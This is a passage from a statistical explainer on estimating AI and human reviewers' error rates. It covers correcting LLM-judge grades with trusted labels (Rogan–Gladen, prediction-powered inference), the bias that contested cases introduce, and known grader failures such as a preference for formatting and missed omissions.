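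Mixing some agreed cases into the checkers' pile keeps the checkers from assuming that every case is disputed. If the evaluator picks those cases at random, they can also be used to estimate how many mistakes the AI and the human share. Among 200 of the 1,700 agreed cases, checkers would typically find about 8 mistakes. Adding the estimated shared mistakes to the AI's mistakes in the disputed cases puts its error rate at about 12%, plus or minus 2.3 points. Checking agreed cases matters most when developers have trained the AI on past human decisions, because it may have learned the humans' mistakes.

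Finally, the cases must be a random sample of all cases. Suppose people contest only refusals, and an evaluator runs the AI on just the human's 480 contested decisions. The human was wrong in 300 of them, or 62.5%. If the AI does as well on these 480 cases as on similar cases in the table, it gets 90 of those 300 wrong, along with 84 of the 180 that the human got right. Its error rate is 36%, so it looks much better than the human. If the evaluator instead runs the human on the AI's 356 contested decisions, the human looks better, with an error rate of 39% compared with the AI's 51%. Each reviewer looks worse than the other when the sample is drawn from its own contested decisions.

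## Using an AI grader to extend a small set of trusted labels

A paired comparison can need hundreds of human checks, but an organisation may only be able to afford 200. It could instead have an AI grader mark every decision as right or wrong, and use 200 human verdicts, the trusted labels, to correct for the grader's mistakes. The grader is usually a large language model with written instructions, so researchers often call it an LLM judge. People make mistakes too, so the correction can at best recover what those people would have concluded about every case.

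Some graders need little correction. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026), the model Opus 4.8 and a human annotator sorted 720 cases into three categories and agreed on 98.8% of them, though the annotator knew the study's hypotheses. Other graders make many more mistakes. In Farahat's job-postings study, a 95% confidence interval calculated as if the AI's labels were all correct contained the true pay gap in none of 200 resampled datasets. The large number of postings made the interval narrow, but errors in the labels shifted it away from the true gap.

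### Correcting for the grader's error rates

Suppose an AI reviewer has made 10,000 decisions in difficult cases, and 6,000 of them are right. A grader marks 90% of the right decisions as right, which is its sensitivity here, and 70% of the wrong ones as wrong, which is its specificity. It therefore marks 5,400 right decisions and 1,200 wrong ones as right, a raw rate of 66%. In general,

raw rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

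Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (raw rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example this is (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.36 / 0.6, or 60%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening. The earlier formula for a checker who is wrong 10% of the time is a special case where both error rates are the same.

The denominator is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that is as likely to mark a wrong decision correct as a right one. When the true rate changes, the raw rate changes by J times as much. With a J of 0.6, an improvement from 60% to 70% in the true rate raises the raw rate by only 6 points, for example from 66% to 72%.

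An evaluator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, which contains cases with both a trusted label and the grader's verdict. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from this step. Leaving out small-sample adjustments, the variance is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × q0(1 − q0)/m0 + t² × q1(1 − q1)/m1] / J²

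Here p is the raw rate among n graded decisions, t is the corrected rate, q1 is sensitivity and q0 is specificity. The calibration set contains m1 right decisions and m0 wrong ones.

With 200 random labels, 120 of right decisions and 80 of wrong ones, the margin of error in the example is about ±8.7 points. Ignoring the uncertainty in the calibration set would give only ±1.5. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, the interval that included this uncertainty contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while an interval around the raw rate almost never did unless the grader's two kinds of error cancelled out.

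An evaluator who builds a calibration set from a pool of labelled cases can choose how many right and wrong decisions to include. Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot, for example 10 of each, followed by a split of roughly

m0 / m1 = (1/p − 1) × √((1 − q0) / (1 − q1))

The human in the running example is right 90% of the time. If the grader recognises 95% of right decisions and 90% of wrong ones, the rule assigns 164 of 200 labels to right decisions and gives a margin of ±3.8 points, compared with ±4.6 for an equal split. A simple random sample, with about 180 right decisions, does as well, so the rule mainly helps people who would otherwise split the labels equally.

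Correcting the grader's results can give a less precise estimate than using the trusted labels alone. In the first example, the margin is ±8.7 points with the correction, but would be ±6.8 with just the 200 random labels. Under the condition that Lee and colleagues derive, a grader that is equally accurate on right and wrong decisions must be about 86% accurate to improve on the labels alone when 60% of decisions are right, and about 93% accurate when 90% are. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two AI answers, was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

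### Correcting by the average gap

Prediction-powered inference makes better use of random labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, adapted it from older methods in survey sampling. The evaluator never has to estimate sensitivity or specificity:

1. Average the grader's scores over all the decisions, counting 1 for "right" and 0 for "wrong". In the example, this is 66%.
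2. Have people label a random sample, say 200 decisions. They would typically find 120 right.
3. Subtract the grader's score from the label for each sampled decision, and average the differences. The grader wrongly fails 12 right decisions (+1 each) and wrongly passes 24 wrong ones (−1 each), so the average gap is −12/200, or −6 points.
4. Add this gap to the first average. The estimate is 66% − 6% = 60%.

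The standard error is

√(variance of the gaps / labelled cases + variance of the scores / graded cases)

Since the grader can grade thousands of cases, the first term matters most. The method therefore improves on the labels alone if the gaps vary less than the labels do, by enough to offset the second term. For right-or-wrong verdicts, the grader must disagree with people on roughly less than t × (1 − t) of decisions, where t is the true share of decisions that are right. In the example, it disagrees on 18%, and the limit is 24%. But when 90% of decisions are right, the limit is only 9%, so a grader that disagrees with people on 12% would make the estimate worse.

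A tuned version, PPI++, avoids most of this risk by multiplying the grader's contribution by a number between 0 and 1, which the software chooses to minimise the estimate's variance. If the grader is useless, the number is close to 0 and the estimate relies almost entirely on the trusted labels.

| Method, with 200 random labels | Margin of error | Random labels that would be as precise on their own |
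|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | ±6.8 points | 200 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±8.7 points | about 120 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.9 points | about 265 |
| Tuned version | ±5.4 points | about 320 |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples when the labelled cases are chosen at random. The gain over using labels alone depends on the task. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 189 labels with an image classifier's help and 449 without it. To show a link between income and private health insurance, they needed 5,569 labels instead of 6,653.

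The gain can disappear when there are very few labels. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) cites a result that, for normally distributed data, the scores help only if their correlation with the labels exceeds 1/√(m − 2), where m is the number of labels. With 27 labels, the correlation must exceed 0.2.

Another danger is using the same labels twice, for example to train the grader and then to correct it. The grader is then more accurate on those cases than on the rest, so the correction is too small. In one test by Song and colleagues, intervals that should have contained the truth 90% of the time did so only about half the time. An evaluator who uses labelled cases to improve the grader's instructions runs a similar risk and should keep a separate set for the correction.

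### When the trusted labels come from contested cases

Appeal verdicts used as trusted labels tend to come from hard cases, because people rarely contest a decision that is obviously right, and staff may fix an obvious mistake before it reaches a formal review. An organisation may still want to use these verdicts, since it has already paid for them.

Suppose the grader's sensitivity is 0.75 and its specificity 0.6 on contested cases. The raw rate for all decisions is still 66%, so the Rogan–Gladen formula gives

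(0.66 + 0.6 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.6 − 1) = 0.26 / 0.35 = 74%

The true rate is 60%, so the "corrected" figure is further off than the raw one. This can also happen when contested cases are easier than the rest. If people contest mainly glaring mistakes, and the grader catches 90% of those, the formula gives 70%.

An advantage of Rogan–Gladen here is that its estimates of the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay correct even if people contest wrong decisions more often than right ones, as long as they otherwise contest at random. Wrong decisions are then overrepresented among the contested cases, but the formula calculates one measure from right decisions only and the other from wrong decisions only. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen for this reason. In their simulations, it stayed accurate when the calibration set and the graded cases had different shares of right answers, while prediction-powered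 inference did not.

Prediction-powered inference fails here because the average gap depends on the mix of right and wrong decisions. Suppose people contest 30% of the 4,000 wrong decisions and 2% of the 6,000 right ones, as with the human in the running example. The appeal body then labels 1,200 wrong decisions and 120 right ones. The grader passes 360 of the wrong ones and 108 of the right ones, so the average gap is (120 − 468)/1,320, or −26 points, when the gap across all 10,000 decisions is −6.

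| Source of the trusted labels | Rogan–Gladen | Prediction-powered inference | Labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Contested cases, as easy to grade as the rest | 60% | 40% | 9% |
| Contested cases that are harder to grade | 74% | 32% | 9% |

The middle row is too optimistic to rely on because it is valid only if the contested mistakes are typical of all mistakes, including wrongful approvals that nobody contests. We can't tell from the appeals record whether they are typical.

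Song and colleagues tested this kind of labelling on about 46,000 house-price records. They made expensive houses 2, 5 or 10 times as likely to have a label, then estimated how prices relate to income and other factors. Every method gave biased results, including using the labels alone, and the bias generally grew with the multiplier. Contests can skew which cases get labelled even more strongly, as the baseball challenges did.

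An evaluator can look for the problem by comparing the grader's scores on contested and uncontested decisions. In the example, the grader passes 35% of the contested decisions and 71% of the others, so the contested ones are not a fair sample. As with any comparison of recorded details, similar scores would not prove that the sample is fair.

### Known weights and guessed weights

Decisions can have unequal chances of being checked, as in a stratified audit, if the evaluator knows those chances. Suppose people check 10% of the decisions that the grader failed and 1% of those it passed. They find that 60 of the 340 checked fails were right decisions and 12 of the 66 checked passes were wrong ones. Without weights, the average gap is (60 − 12)/406, or +12 points, and the estimate is 78%. Inverse probability weighting multiplies the 60 by 10 and the 12 by 100, so the gap becomes (600 − 1,200)/10,000,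 or −6 points, and the estimate is 60% again.

*Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) covers the related problem of estimating a rate for only the unlabelled cases. A labelled case that had a 10% chance of being labelled then gets a weight of 9, because it represents nine unlabelled cases.

Nobody sets the chance that a decision is contested, so the evaluator has to guess it from the records. Suppose the evaluator estimates it from the grader's verdict. In the example, people contest 7.1% of the decisions that the grader passed and 25.1% of those it failed. These rates are exactly right, but weighting each contested case by the inverse of its rate gives an estimate of 16%, which is worse than the unweighted 40%. The rates don't account for whether the decision was wrong, which is the main reason people contest it. Weights of 1/0.3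 for wrong decisions and 1/0.02 for right ones would work, but an evaluator who knew those chances of a contest could calculate the error rate from the appeals record without a grader.

### Why comparisons are more fragile

When an evaluator uses one grader to compare two reviewers, calibrating it on only one reviewer's decisions can give wrong results for the other, because the grader's error rates may differ between them. Suppose that in the running example the grader wrongly fails 5% of either reviewer's right decisions. It catches 90% of the human's mistakes but only 70% of the AI's, perhaps because the AI justifies its mistakes better.

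| | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 10.0% | 12.0% |
| Share that the grader marks wrong | 13.5% | 12.8% |
| Corrected with the human's calibration set | 10.0% | 9.2% |
| Corrected with separate calibration sets | 10.0% | 12.0% |

The shared calibration reverses the ranking. The grader misses an extra 20% of the AI's mistakes, which lowers the AI's raw figure by 2.4 points. Dividing by a J of 0.85 increases that reduction to 2.8 points, and dividing by a J of 0.3 would increase it to 8.

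Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal like this in real data. Two small language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro, and another model, Mistral Large, graded their answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5.

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
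| Raw grades | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, separate calibration | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Only the last method got the direction right, and its interval did not contain the true value. The grader's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's, so its verdicts on Gemma were almost useless. Fiedler recommends reporting the grader's J for each model, and the difference between the two values with a confidence interval, before trusting a comparison.

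Shared calibration can mislead even when two models pass that test. On mathematics questions, J was 0.40 for one model and 0.52 for the other, and the interval for the difference included zero. The models were almost equally accurate, but shared calibration put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points, with an interval that excluded zero. A separate calibration set for each model is safer but doubles the labelling.

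### Mistakes that graders tend to miss

A grader's error rates can differ between reviewers because the reviewers write differently. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with formatting such as headings and lists. Four of the five strongly preferred the formatted version. On a subset of 30 pairs, they chose it 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human annotators. The order of the answers had little effect, and the effect of length varied by model. These models are no longer current, but an evaluator can easily remove the risk by putting every reviewer's reasons into the same format before grading.

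Developers can also correct a grader's confidence separately for groups of cases, such as pairs in which one answer is much longer. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) proves that a correction based on a numerical summary of the text can leave a group's bias in place if the summary captures neither the group nor the grader's errors on that group. Developers can solve this by specifying the group explicitly, but only for biases that someone has thought of.

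Graders' failure to notice missing information is harder to fix. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) removed a fact from some medical consultation notes and added or altered a fact in others. They measured how often eight grader designs scored the flawed note below the intact one, where guessing would give 50%. The designs did so 79% to 94% of the time for added or altered facts, but only 50% to 63% of the time for omissions. Different wording, voting and automatic prompt improvement did not make them usable for finding omissions in single notes.

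Listing the facts in the consultation and checking the note for each one helped. Of two versions, the one better at finding omissions flagged 36.9% of the notes that had one and 6.2% of those that did not, a difference (Youden's J) of about 0.31. If 30% of notes had an omission, combining 200 random labels with this grader using the Rogan–Gladen correction would give an estimate only as precise as one from about 36 labels alone. Using tuned prediction-powered inference instead would match the precision of about 235 labels alone.

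Fox and colleagues cite another study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, so human labels can cover omissions that the grader misses. But those labels have to come from an audit. A claimant may not know that a reviewer overlooked a document, so the appeals process can miss the omission too.

### Choosing a method

The way people selected the labelled cases matters most, because a better grader or more labels can't make up for an unknown selection process.

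| How people selected the labelled cases | Method | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the decisions under evaluation | Tuned prediction-powered inference | Enough labels to include a reasonable number of mistakes |
| With known but unequal chances | The same, with weights | Every decision had some chance of selection |
| From an earlier batch with a different share of mistakes | Rogan–Gladen | A high J, and the same grader error rates in both batches |
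| Through appeals or complaints | Neither | Label a random sample first |

The number of mistakes among the labels matters more than the number of labels. With an error rate of 10%, 50 random labels contain about five mistakes, which is too few to estimate how often the grader misses a mistake. In that case, the evaluator should report the result from the labels alone, with its wide interval. With 400 random labels and the grader that catches 90% of the human's mistakes, the tuned method is about as precise as using 860 labels alone.

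A few random labels can give a better estimate than many contested ones. In the example where 60% of decisions are right, 50 random labels with no grader would usually give an estimate within 14 points of the truth, while prediction-powered inference with 1,320 contested labels misses it by 20 points or more.
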